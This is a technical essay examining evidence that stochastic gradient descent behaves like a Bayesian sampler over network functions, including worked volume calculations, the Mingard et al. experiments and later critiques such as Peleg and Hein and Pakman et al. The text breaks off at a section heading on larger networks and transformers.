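# What evidence that SGD acts like a Bayesian sampler shows about the mechanisms inside trained networks

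## Parameters, functions and random sampling

According to the Bayesian-sampler account of deep learning, training a neural network in the standard way gives much the same results as drawing networks at random until one fits the training data. The account grew out of work at the University of Oxford between 2018 and 2020, in which Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis compared how often the two procedures arrive at the same outputs on examples outside the training data. Some readers have since drawn conclusions from that work about the inside of trained networks, including in arguments about whether a trained system could hide its aims. Judging those conclusions requires understanding what a network is and what it means for two networks to compute the same function.

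### Networks and training

A neural network consists of a fixed rule for computing and a long list of numbers, called parameters, that the rule uses. The rule is made up mostly of units, each of which multiplies every input by a parameter called a weight, adds up the results and another parameter called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training changes only the parameters, not the arrangement of layers and connections, which is called the architecture.

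Training begins with random initialisation, which draws every parameter from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero. At this point the network already computes something, but nothing useful. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, then runs a small batch of training examples through the network, measures the error, works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce it, and moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. It repeats this batch after batch, typically until the network fits the training set. Runs from different random starts end at different parameters, so a training method produces a distribution of results.

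Large networks predict new cases well even though they are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples. By the standards of classical statistics, such a model can fit anything, including noise, and should therefore predict badly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained several standard architectures on data whose true labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels easily, with no change to the model or training method, but did no better than chance on new examples. Networks that do well on real data could therefore have memorised it without learning anything that carries over to new examples, which leaves the question of why they didn't.

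*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with seven binary inputs, which allow 128 input patterns. A training set of 64 patterns leaves the other 64 unlabelled, and there are 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, ways to label them. A learner that picks one of these uniformly at random fits the training data perfectly and performs at chance on the rest. Networks do much better than that on simple targets, so something must favour a tiny minority of the functions that fit the training data.

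*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that overparameterisation and the harmless fitting of noise also occur in other kinds of model, and that decades-old frameworks can explain them. Its explanation is a "soft" preference for some solutions over others, which is close in spirit to the Oxford account. But *Memorization in image classification* (2026) still calls generalisation a central puzzle, and reports that networks which perfectly memorise the same random labels differ substantially on unseen inputs.

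### The parameter-function map and volume

The Oxford group studies how much of the parameter space each function takes up. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the parameters the function the network then computes. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) fix a finite set of inputs and define a function as the list of labels the network gives them. Two networks that give the same labels on this set therefore count as the same function, even if they differ on other inputs.

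The map from parameters to functions is many-to-one. Mingard's blog post *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions* uses the example of a network that has to sort 100 images of handwritten digits into even and odd. A function is then a string of 100 zeros and ones, one label per image. A small change to one parameter will generally change the network's raw outputs, but it may well leave every label unchanged.

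The volume of a function is the probability that parameters drawn from the initialisation distribution compute it. If the distribution is uniform over some region, the volume is the share of that region where the parameters compute the function. With 100 images there are about 10^30 possible functions, so if all had equal volume, each would have a volume of about 10^-30. Mingard drew ten million random networks and found that a single function can have a volume as high as 0.05.

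A case small enough to work by hand shows where such differences come from. Take a single threshold unit with two binary inputs, a and b. It outputs 1 when x·a + y·b + z is positive and 0 otherwise, and the three parameters x, y and z are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The parameter space is then a cube with sides of length 2 and volume 8. There are four input patterns and so sixteen conceivable functions. The sums that decide the outputs are:

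- z for the input (0,0)
- y + z for (0,1)
- x + z for (1,0)
- x + y + z for (1,1)

AND outputs 1 only on (1,1), so it needs the first three sums to be negative and the last to be positive. (Cases where a sum is exactly zero have no volume.) Write c for −z. Since z is negative, c lies between 0 and 1, and the remaining conditions become x < c, y < c and x + y > c. Together these imply that x and y are both positive. For a given c, then, the point (x, y) lies in a square of side c, in the half beyond the diagonal x + y = c, which is a triangle of area c²/2. Integrating this area from c = 0 to c = 1 gives 1/6, and dividing by the cube's volume, 8, gives 1/48.

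The constant function 1 needs all four sums to be positive. For a given positive z, x and y must both exceed −z, which leaves a square of side 1 + z. The condition for input (1,1), x + y + z > 0, cuts a triangle of area z²/2 off one corner. Integrating (1 + z)² − z²/2 from 0 to 1 gives 13/6, and dividing by 8 gives a volume of 13/48. For OR, z is negative and x and y must again exceed −z, so the area is (1 + z)². Integrating from −1 to 0 gives 1/3, and dividing by 8 gives a volume of 2/48. Changing the sign of all three parameters flips every output, so a function and its negation always have the same volume.

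The unit cannot compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR requires x + z and y + z to be positive and z to be negative. Adding the two positive sums gives x + y + 2z > 0, so x + y + z > −z > 0. The unit therefore outputs 1 on (1,1), where XOR outputs 0.

| Functions | Outputs on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Volume of each |
|---|---|---|
| constant 0; constant 1 | 0000; 1111 | 13/48 |
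| AND; NAND | 0001; 1110 | 1/48 |
| OR; NOR | 0111; 1000 | 2/48 |
| a; not a | 0011; 1100 | 2/48 |
| b; not b | 0101; 1010 | 2/48 |
| a and not b; a implies b | 0010; 1101 | 2/48 |
| b and not a; b implies a | 0100; 1011 | 2/48 |
| XOR; XNOR | 0110; 1001 | 0 |

The volumes add up to 1. A reader commenting under the LessWrong post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* calculated them for AND, OR and constant 1, and was surprised that constant 1 has a larger volume than OR even though it requires four conditions and OR only three. The conditions for constant 1 mostly overlap, since a large positive z satisfies all four at once, whereas meeting one of the conditions for AND can make others harder to meet.

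These numbers assume that the parameters are drawn uniformly from the cube. If x, y and z are instead drawn from identical bell curves, the probability of OR stays at 2/48, but that of AND falls from about 2.1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. Any claim about volumes therefore depends on the chosen distribution over parameters.

The tilt towards constant functions also appears with more than two inputs. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied a threshold unit with n binary inputs and no threshold term. Let t be the number of input patterns on which the unit outputs 1. They proved that if the distribution of the weights is symmetric under changes of sign, every t from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and shows that each of the 2^n ways of choosing their signs gives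 a different t. Only one function has t = 0, but many functions share the same probability at each middling t, so on average each of them is much less likely. Adding a threshold term or ReLU layers generally strengthens the tilt. The paper reports an exception. If the inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and there is no threshold term, the single unit always outputs 1 on half of its inputs.

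### From prior to posterior

The volumes form a Bayesian prior, written P(f), which is the probability of each function f before any data come in. Rejection sampling is the easiest way to see how training data turn this prior into a posterior. It draws parameter settings, keeps those that fit the data and discards the rest. The settings that remain are a fair sample from the posterior. *Fundamentals and Recent Developments in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Lintusaari, Gutmann and colleagues, 2016) presents this as an exact method for discrete data, and notes its earlier use to build intuition for Bayesian inference in general.

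Suppose the training set S for the threshold unit has two examples, with output 1 on (0,0) and output 1 on (1,1). Four of the sixteen functions agree with S: constant 1, "a implies b", "b implies a" and XNOR. Their volumes are 13/48, 2/48, 2/48 and 0, so on average 17 draws in 48 agree with S. Among those draws, constant 1 has a share of 13/17, each implication has 2/17, and XNOR never appears. On the unseen input (1,0), the random sampler therefore outputs 1 with probability 15/17, while a learner that gave the four functions equal weight would output 1 with probability 1/2. The sampler's preference for 1 comes entirely from the volumes, since the training examples don't favour either output.

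Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S). The likelihood P(S|f) is 1 if f agrees with every training example and 0 otherwise, and P(S) is the total volume of the functions that agree, here 17/48. The function posterior, P_B(f|S), is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes f, given that it fits S. Since P(S) is the same for every f, the ratio between the probabilities of two functions that both fit the data is the same in the posterior as in the prior.

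Rejection sampling is wasteful because it needs an average of 1/P(S) draws for one success. That number is under three for the threshold unit but soon becomes impractical for anything larger. Lintusaari and colleagues ran 20 million simulations of a very simple model of tuberculosis transmission, with one unknown parameter, and only 40,000 matched the data. Neural network researchers call rejection sampling Guess & Check, as in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025). In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note that experiments that actually used it stopped at 32 training examples with two classes, because the computation required grows so fast. Any comparison between SGD and random sampling on a realistic problem therefore has to estimate the posterior indirectly.

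### Where the idea came from

The claim that volume explains generalisation goes back to Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They took a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, drew up to 10^10 random parameter settings and counted how often each of the 2^128 possible functions came up. All the high-probability functions were simple, meaning that their output strings had short descriptions under a standard compression measure (Lempel-Ziv complexity). They estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated from a fitted curve, since 10^10 draws can show only the top ten or so orders of magnitude. To extend the result to trained networks, they assumed informally that SGD samples close to uniformly from the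 parameters that fit the training data.

Functions with large volume are simple, but a simple function can have a small volume. Mingard gives the identity function as an example in the comments on the LessWrong post. A later study by Mingard, Rees and colleagues was a better test of whether the bias towards simplicity matters. It used networks with a different activation function (tanh), for which a wider spread of initial weights weakens the bias. The networks with the weaker bias generalised significantly worse on simple targets, though SGD trained both kinds to zero error. Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions had about 10^25 times the average probability, but the number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so the complex functions together outweighed them. This is good evidence that volumes affect which functions training finds, at least in small networks.

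All of this concerns lists of outputs, and a volume includes every parameter setting that produces the same list. Take the constant function 1. With x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0.5, the unit always outputs 1 because its inputs have no effect on the sum. With x = 0.9, y = −0.4 and z = 0.5, each input changes the sum, but the unit still always outputs 1 because the sum stays above zero, ranging from 0.1 to 1.4. Both settings count towards the function's volume of 13/48. If training and random sampling produce the same functions equally often, what does that show about how the network computes them?

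## What the sampling experiments measured

Mingard and colleagues published the main sampling experiments in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021. For each combination of network and data, they trained the network many times, in most cases between ten thousand and a million, each time from a new random start. They recorded how each trained copy labelled a small set of unseen examples. They then estimated how often the same labels would come up if they drew parameters at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data.

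### Two probabilities

Random sampling starts from the prior. Write θ for a full setting of the parameters, P_par(θ) for the distribution it comes from, and M for the parameter-function map. Then

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. This is the volume of f again, and the function posterior P_B(f|S) is still P(f)/P(S) if f fits the training set S, and 0 otherwise.

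For an optimiser, meaning SGD or one of its variants, the corresponding quantity is

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ_end) = f] P_OPT(θ_end | θ_start, S) P_init(θ_start) dθ_start dθ_end

Here P_init is the distribution of random starts, and the middle factor is the probability that training on S leads from θ_start to θ_end. Training stops after the first epoch (a full pass through the training set) at which the network classifies every training example correctly. Runs that don't reach that point within a fixed limit are excluded. For plain SGD, this quantity is called the training probability, P_SGD(f|S). Mingard and colleagues describe it as a measure of f's "basin of attraction", roughly the set of starting points from which training ends at f.

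Like a volume, P_OPT(f|S) counts every run that ends at f, however far apart the final parameters lie.

### Functions as strings of test labels

The experiments define a network's function by its labels on a finite set of inputs, made up of the training set S and a separate test set E. An image classifier can label any image, and two training runs would almost never agree on all of them, so if functions were compared on every possible image, each would appear only once in the count. Mingard and colleagues keep only networks that fit S perfectly. These networks can differ only on E, so a network's labels on E are enough to identify its function.

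The term "test set" led a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, to wonder whether the experiments only compared how much probability the two methods gave to the correct test answers, which would have been a much weaker result. Skalse replied that the comparison does not use the correct labels. The experiments use the test images to group networks, and two networks that make the same mistakes fall in the same group. The correct labels matter only afterwards, for counting each function's errors.

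The test set E has to be small because the probability of any single string falls roughly exponentially with its length. Suppose the most common string on 100 images turns up in one run out of 100. If another 100 images behave the same way, the most common string on all 200 turns up in about one run out of 10,000. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed, so an experiment that needed a million runs would need about a trillion. Most of the experiments used 100 test examples and some used 50.

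### The main run

The best-documented experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with even digits labelled 0 and odd digits labelled 1. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each and was fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The training set had 10,000 images and the test set had 100. Mingard and colleagues trained the network a million times, using plain SGD with a software library's default settings. The loss, the error that training reduces, was the mean squared difference between the network's raw output and a target of −1 or 1. They labelled each test image according to whether the raw output was positive.

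Rejection sampling was infeasible with 10,000 training images, so the group estimated the posterior with a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). As the layers of a randomly drawn network widen without limit, its raw outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for different inputs are correlated. An exact formula then gives the distribution of the test outputs once the training outputs are known, and sampling from it takes little compute. The group drew a million sets of 100 test outputs and converted each set into a string of labels. This procedure never builds a finite network, so there are no hidden layers to inspect, which limits what it can show about learned features.

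The stand-in also departs from the definitions in two smaller ways. It requires the training outputs to lie close to their targets (the allowed noise has a standard deviation of about 0.045), whereas SGD stopped as soon as every output had the right sign. The SGD runs also began with all biases at zero, while the Gaussian process assumed a small random spread in them. Neither difference seems to have affected the main run much, since the results agree so well.

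Of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions, the same few tens made up 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. For these functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior draws. The networks trained by SGD got 1.88 per cent of the test images wrong on average, compared with 1.61 per cent for the random sampler. The function-level match is the closeness of P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S) for the functions that training commonly finds.

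About 23,000 of the million SGD runs ended outside the shared set, compared with about 400 of the million posterior draws. SGD therefore reached nearly everything that random sampling commonly produces, but its results were spread somewhat more widely, which is consistent with its slightly higher error.

Some of the agreement follows from accuracy alone. Any two methods that make about two mistakes in 100 must both stay close to the correct string of labels, and only 166,751 of the 10^30 functions make three errors or fewer. But the methods agreed on a few tens of functions, far fewer than 166,751, and two accurate methods could easily have preferred different ones.

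The same paper tested a third method, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes training by gradient descent in the limit of infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. Its average error, 1.69 per cent, lies between those of the other two methods. Yet the functions it found in ten million draws covered only 65.8 per cent of the SGD probability and 77.5 per cent of the posterior, even though the NTK models gradient descent and random sampling does not. Coverage was low because the NTK put much of its weight on a single function with two errors. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the infinitely small steps were responsible but had no settled explanation. The result shows that methods with nearly equal accuracy can differ noticeably in the functions they find, so similar accuracy alone did not guarantee the match between SGD and the posterior.

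The million training runs can't measure probabilities much below one in a million, so for nearly all of the 10^30 functions P_SGD is known only to be small. To study the posterior over a wider range, Mingard and colleagues took the correct test labels, flipped a chosen number of them at random and estimated the posterior probability of the resulting function with a further approximation. The estimates fell by more than 200 orders of magnitude as the number of errors rose from none to all 100. They conjecture that SGD follows the posterior across this whole range.

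### Errors on different images

The 913 points near the plot's diagonal provide far fewer than 913 separate confirmations, because the functions' probabilities can be approximated from the error rates on individual test images. Mingard and colleagues calculated the share of networks that misclassify each image, then predicted the probability of every function by multiplying these shares together, as if errors on different images were independent. The predictions came close to the observed frequencies for both SGD and the Gaussian process, so errors on different images are nearly independent, at least among the functions common enough to count.

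Suppose, as an invented example, that networks differ in their answers on only three images. The error rates on these images are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.20 under random sampling, and 0.85, 0.45 and 0.25 under SGD. For each method, multiplying the probabilities of a right or wrong answer on each image gives the probabilities of all eight functions.

| Images labelled wrongly | Random sampling | SGD |
|---|---|---|
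| none | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| first | 0.432 | 0.351 |
| second | 0.032 | 0.051 |
| third | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| first and second | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| first and third | 0.108 | 0.117 |
| second and third | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| all three | 0.072 | 0.096 |

On a logarithmic plot, these eight points would lie close to the diagonal across more than one order of magnitude, but they come from only three similarities, one for each image. Ten doubtful images would give 1,024 points from only ten similarities.

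In the main run, the 913 points reflect at most 100 error rates, which vary by many orders of magnitude. Most of the probability depends on a handful of images that networks often get wrong. Five images that could go either way would already give 32 functions, which is about the "few tens" that account for 90 per cent of the probability. Mingard and colleagues note that SGD and the Gaussian process agree fairly tightly on the highest error rates, and that this helps to explain the agreement everywhere else. The main plot is therefore good evidence that the same few images are hard for both methods, to about the same degree, and that errors combine almost independently in both.

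That result is still substantive, but it is easier to explain than 913 separate coincidences would be. A badly written 4 that looks like a 9 is hard for most classifiers, however they work. The tangent-kernel comparison suggests that the images alone don't determine how errors are distributed, since that method used the same images and spread its errors differently.

If near-independence also holds for larger test sets, multiplying the probabilities for small batches of images gives those for large batches, which gets around the limit on test set size. However, nobody could check the product by counting.

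### Other networks, data and optimisers

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing, which they divided into two groups. IMDb contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the ionosphere dataset is a small collection of radar measurements with 34 features per case. They also tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, and an LSTM, which reads text word by word while keeping a memory of earlier words. The optimisers included Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, four popular variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each parameter during training.

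Many of these runs used cross-entropy loss, which is more common for classification than squared error and faster to train with. The Gaussian process posterior has no exact formula for this loss, so the group approximated it with expectation propagation, which ranks functions reasonably well but underestimates their probabilities. To compensate, they multiplied all the estimates for a given system by a constant so that the total came to 1. The constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. Multiplying by a constant shifts every point on a logarithmic plot by the same distance, so it can't create a correlation. But because of this rescaling, the cross-entropy plots are poor evidence that the two probabilities are equal in size.

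The runs with squared error avoid this problem. For several of them, the paper reports what share of each distribution falls on functions that both methods found.

| Network and data | Optimiser | Share of posterior on shared functions | Share of training runs on shared functions | Average error, random sampling | Average error, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 99.96% | 97.70% | 1.61% | 1.88% |
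| LSTM, film reviews | Adadelta | 54.1% | 77.0% | 5.04% | 5.22% |
| Fully connected, ionosphere | Adam | 43.1% | 99.8% | 5.41% | 4.59% |
| Fully connected, MNIST with 20% of training labels randomised | SGD | 99.3% | 24.3% | 5.80% | 13.4% |

The overlap for film reviews is hard to judge because the samples were small, with 2,200 training runs and 26,000 posterior draws, and rare functions can easily appear in one sample and not the other. On the ionosphere data, random sampling found nearly everything that Adam found, but more than half of its draws were functions that Adam never found. The match was also weaker with less training data. With Adagrad as the optimiser and 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, the functions found by random sampling covered only about 40 per cent of the training probability. One convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST arrived at the same function more than 99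 per cent of the time under both SGD and random sampling, so the close agreement there concerns only a single function.

The match between SGD and random sampling failed most clearly in the experiment with randomised labels. Three-quarters of the SGD runs ended at functions that random sampling never produced, and SGD made more than twice as many errors. Mingard and colleagues explain this failure using their argument for why the match should exist, which is a heuristic and not a proof. If some functions have volumes many orders of magnitude larger than others, training is likely to reach the large ones first, much as evolution tends to find the molecular shapes that the greatest number of genetic sequences produce. The argument only works if the differences in volume are big enough to outweigh all other influences on training. Randomised labels flatten the posterior, so those other influences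 have a visible effect. The failure is therefore roughly what one would expect from the heuristic, which counts in its favour, but it also means that the match depends on the data as well as on the network and the optimiser.

The paper calls the remaining differences "second order". In the cross-entropy runs on MNIST with batches of 128 images, the average error was 1.02 per cent with RMSprop, 1.23 with Adadelta, 2.20 with Adam and 2.63 with Adagrad. The posterior is the same in all four cases, so the optimiser must account for the spread. Batch size also matters. Adam's error was 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 and 2.67 with batches of 512, though quadrupling the learning rate (the size of the steps) for the larger batches lowered their error to 2.14. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better instead. Training for another 64 epochs after the network had fitted the data lowered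 Adam's error from 2.20 to 1.73 per cent and, on average, moved the function probabilities closer to the posterior.

A doubling of the error is tiny compared with a posterior that varies by 200 orders of magnitude, but large to someone choosing an optimiser. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why overparameterised networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better. They explain the first by the volumes of parameter space that different functions occupy, and leave much of the second to the optimiser. Similarly, estimating one function's probability to within a factor of ten is precise relative to the range of the whole posterior, but may be of little use in practice.

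One experiment did not use the Gaussian process. The group went back to the small network with seven binary inputs that Valle Pérez and colleagues had studied, drew ten billion random parameter settings, and kept those that agreed with a training set of 32 input patterns. This is rejection sampling, and because there are only 128 possible inputs, each function could be defined by the network's outputs on all of them. SGD's probabilities correlated with the sampled ones and were similar in size for all seven target functions tested. With cross-entropy loss, SGD favoured the most likely functions even more than random sampling did, by about a factor of two. But the targets had to be functions that random networks produce fairly often, because otherwise too few draws would have survived. The test therefore supports the match between SGD and random sampling only for targets with large volumes.

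### The dispute over fit

The Alignment Forum commenter who had asked about the test set also objected that the two probabilities differed widely in many of the plots, and that the paper gave no statistical measure of how well they fit each other. The commenter argued that a visible correlation shows that the architecture contributes to a network's preference for some functions over others, but not that SGD contributes little. To show that, one would have to subtract what the posterior explains and find that not much is left.

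After Mingard wrote to the commenter, who then looked at the full paper, the commenter accepted the headline claim on the strength of a rough estimate:

1. Functions with a posterior probability above about 10^-10 typically get around 5 per cent of the test images wrong.
2. SGD mostly finds functions above that line.
3. If the posterior explained everything and SGD added nothing, trained networks should therefore have errors of around 5 per cent.
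4. They do, roughly.

The commenter concluded that the prior accounts for the vast majority of the preference, but acknowledged that the estimate was too coarse to rule out a small contribution from SGD. Skalse agreed that SGD does make a small contribution.

The estimate is reasonable evidence that volumes explain most of why these networks generalise, but it concerns average error and doesn't supply the missing measure of fit for individual functions. For example, the tangent kernel matched SGD's average error to within 0.2 percentage points but missed a third of SGD's probability. The overlap shares in the table above come closest to a measure of fit, and they range from excellent to poor.

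Zach, who summarised the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, also accepted the main point, noting that the correlation is imperfect but improves for the more frequent functions. However, he called approximating random sampling with a Gaussian process "a fairly delicate affair" and was unsure how far the results would carry over to real networks. The paper's side replied that others had used Gaussian processes successfully for much larger image classifiers. Zach also pointed out that SGD stops at the edge of the region where the training error is zero, while random sampling draws from the whole region. He didn't think this mattered much, since most of the volume in high-dimensional spaces lies near the edge. The paper's side added that the runs with extra training, which should move the network further into the region, had changed the probabilities only a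 little.

The match also depends on the random initialisation. Skalse acknowledged that a network whose parameters all start at zero will not behave like a sample from the prior. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, Mingard's plain-language account of the work, says the optimiser may matter more in networks with tanh units and a wide spread of initial weights, which the group had not explored much. Mingard and colleagues add that their tasks were mostly image classification with low error, and that the optimiser's influence may grow on problems where errors are more common. They also note that they mainly used one training set and one test set per task, though a second MNIST test set gave similar results.

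### What the runs did not record

Each training run contributed one string of labels to the count, and each draw from the Gaussian process did the same. The comparison between them left out:

- the final weights and biases, and so whether two runs with the same labels ended anywhere near each other
- the activations of the hidden units on any image
- circuits, meaning the groups of units and connections that carry out particular steps of the computation
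- the size of the raw outputs, of which only the sign survived
- the labels that the trained image and text classifiers would give to inputs outside the test set

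## How the match has fared in later tests

The main run used a Gaussian process in place of randomly drawn networks, while later studies used real, finite networks. Some drew the weights at random, which is only feasible with tiny training sets, and others estimated volumes indirectly. Almost all of them compared average accuracy on unseen examples and did not count how often each function came up. A difference in average accuracy means that SGD and random sampling reach some functions at different rates. These rates can also differ when the averages agree, as happened with the tangent kernel.

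### Guessing the weights

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used rejection sampling, or Guess & Check, on a LeNet, a small convolutional network with just over 10,000 parameters. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept only the networks that fit the training images. Each training set had 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A network of this size can fit the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong, yet the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained by SGD. They proposed the "volume hypothesis" that solutions that generalise well take up far more of the weight space than solutions that don't.

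Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size, sorted the networks by training loss, and compared SGD with guessing only among networks with similar losses. They acknowledge that without this sorting SGD would do much better, because most guessed networks have high losses even though they get every training image right. The function-level match concerns all the networks that fit, whatever their loss, so the unsorted comparison is the relevant one here, and it counts against the match.

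For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues replaced guessing with searches that use no gradients, such as changing one weight at a time. Accuracy was again similar to SGD's. But these searches don't sample by volume, and the group says the results don't directly support its hypothesis.

The architecture affects whether guessing succeeds. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the result still holds when squared error replaces cross-entropy, but not when the architecture is designed to have no bias toward simple functions.

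Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that SGD's accuracy depended on the initial weights. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that correctly classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent on the test images and random sampling 82.8 per cent. With a standard initialisation, which adjusts the spread of the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Large initial weights produce large raw outputs, so the loss and its gradients almost vanish once the network classifies every training image correctly. SGD then in effect stops, while some training images still lie close to the boundary between the two classes.

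The new initialisation did not improve random sampling. In these ReLU networks, multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive constant changes the size of the raw outputs but none of the labels, so wide and narrow uniform distributions give the same function posterior. SGD's results differ greatly between the two distributions, so the posterior can match SGD for at most one of them. With the better initialisation, random sampling made more than four times as many errors as SGD.

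Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all the training images. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, and the final networks looked no different from ones trained in the usual way. This is the strongest evidence against the match at small sample sizes, because SGD moved away from typical fitting networks even when it started from them.

In LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets (convolutional networks with connections that skip layers), widening the layers improved SGD's accuracy but mostly left random sampling's unchanged. Adding layers lowered random sampling's accuracy and either lowered SGD's or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein also estimated margins, meaning how far an image is from the point where the network would change its label, and found that SGD's were larger. They did not compare function frequencies or examine hidden layers.

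Several differences might explain why the main run showed so much closer agreement. It had 10,000 training images instead of 16, and its SGD runs stopped at the first epoch without errors, whereas Peleg and Hein trained for 60 epochs. Training time can't be the whole explanation, because when Peleg and Hein compared networks with similar normalised losses, SGD was still more accurate than random sampling after a single epoch. The main run's random sampler, a Gaussian process, also required raw outputs close to −1 or 1, while Guess & Check accepts any network that gets every training label right, however narrowly. Chiang and colleagues found that guessed networks with lower losses generalise better, so the stricter requirement probably made the main run's random sampler more accurate. But the small Boolean network showed a match without any such requirement.

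### More training images

Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to estimate volumes with more than a few dozen images. Their networks had binary weights, each either −1 or 1. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It is more likely to move to combinations with low estimates, so it eventually visits common and rare combinations about equally often. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

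The group tested three small convolutional networks on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The table gives test accuracies for the simplest network. For random sampling, it lists the accuracy shared by the largest volume of parameter settings that fit every training image.

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
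| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

Across all three networks, SGD's lead in accuracy over random sampling was between 17 and 27 percentage points with 30 training images and between 7 and 12 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that volume becomes the main factor as data accumulate. The trend is less clear in relative terms, because every method makes fewer errors with more data. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. These experiments therefore don't show that the two methods converge. They also could not have shown that the methods learn the same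 functions, because they measured only accuracy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, applied a related method to networks with ordinary continuous weights and up to a million parameters. At low training loss, the states with the most volume did as well as SGD-trained networks on test data, or better. Their advantage over SGD faded at a width of 1,000 units. This supports the claim that volume explains generalisation, but not the match between SGD and random sampling, since a gap counts against the match even when random sampling does better. This study, too, compared only test accuracy or loss.

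### Why random networks generalise at all

A good theoretical explanation now exists for why random sampling does much better than chance. Suppose a random draw of the weights computes the correct function with probability p. Call a network bad if it gets more than a share ε of all inputs wrong. Any given bad network fits n randomly chosen training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Averaged over training sets, bad networks that fit therefore make up at most (1 − ε)^n of random draws, while a share p of draws always fit because they compute the correct function. Among the networks that fit, the share of bad ones is therefore on average at most (1 − ε)^n / p.

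For instance, with p = 2^−100 and 1,000 training examples, fewer than 1 per cent of the networks that fit them would get more than 7.4 per cent of inputs wrong. Even a very small p is enough, because the bound on these high-error networks shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

The remaining step is to show that p is not too small, which *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), by Buzaglo and colleagues, does for cases where a small "teacher" network could have produced the labels. A great many settings of a large network's weights reproduce the small network. If the small network has width w and the large one has width W and depth D, the units that reproduce the small network must ignore all the others, which fixes roughly w·W weights per layer. The rest, most of the W² weights in each layer, can take any value. So p depends on w·W·D rather than on the total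 number of parameters, about W²·D.

Their count requires weights with a limited set of possible values, since a continuous weight has zero probability of being exactly right. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the argument to continuous weights by proving that small changes to the embedded network's weights barely affect its outputs. They also proved bounds for random sampling when some training labels are wrong.

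These theorems don't involve SGD, so they can't establish a match. They also don't show what a typical network that fits the data looks like inside. The embedded network is used only to prove that good solutions have enough volume. To handle wrong labels, Madhow and Wang add a component that memorises them, but they say they don't expect a randomly drawn network to contain it.

### Larger networks and transformers

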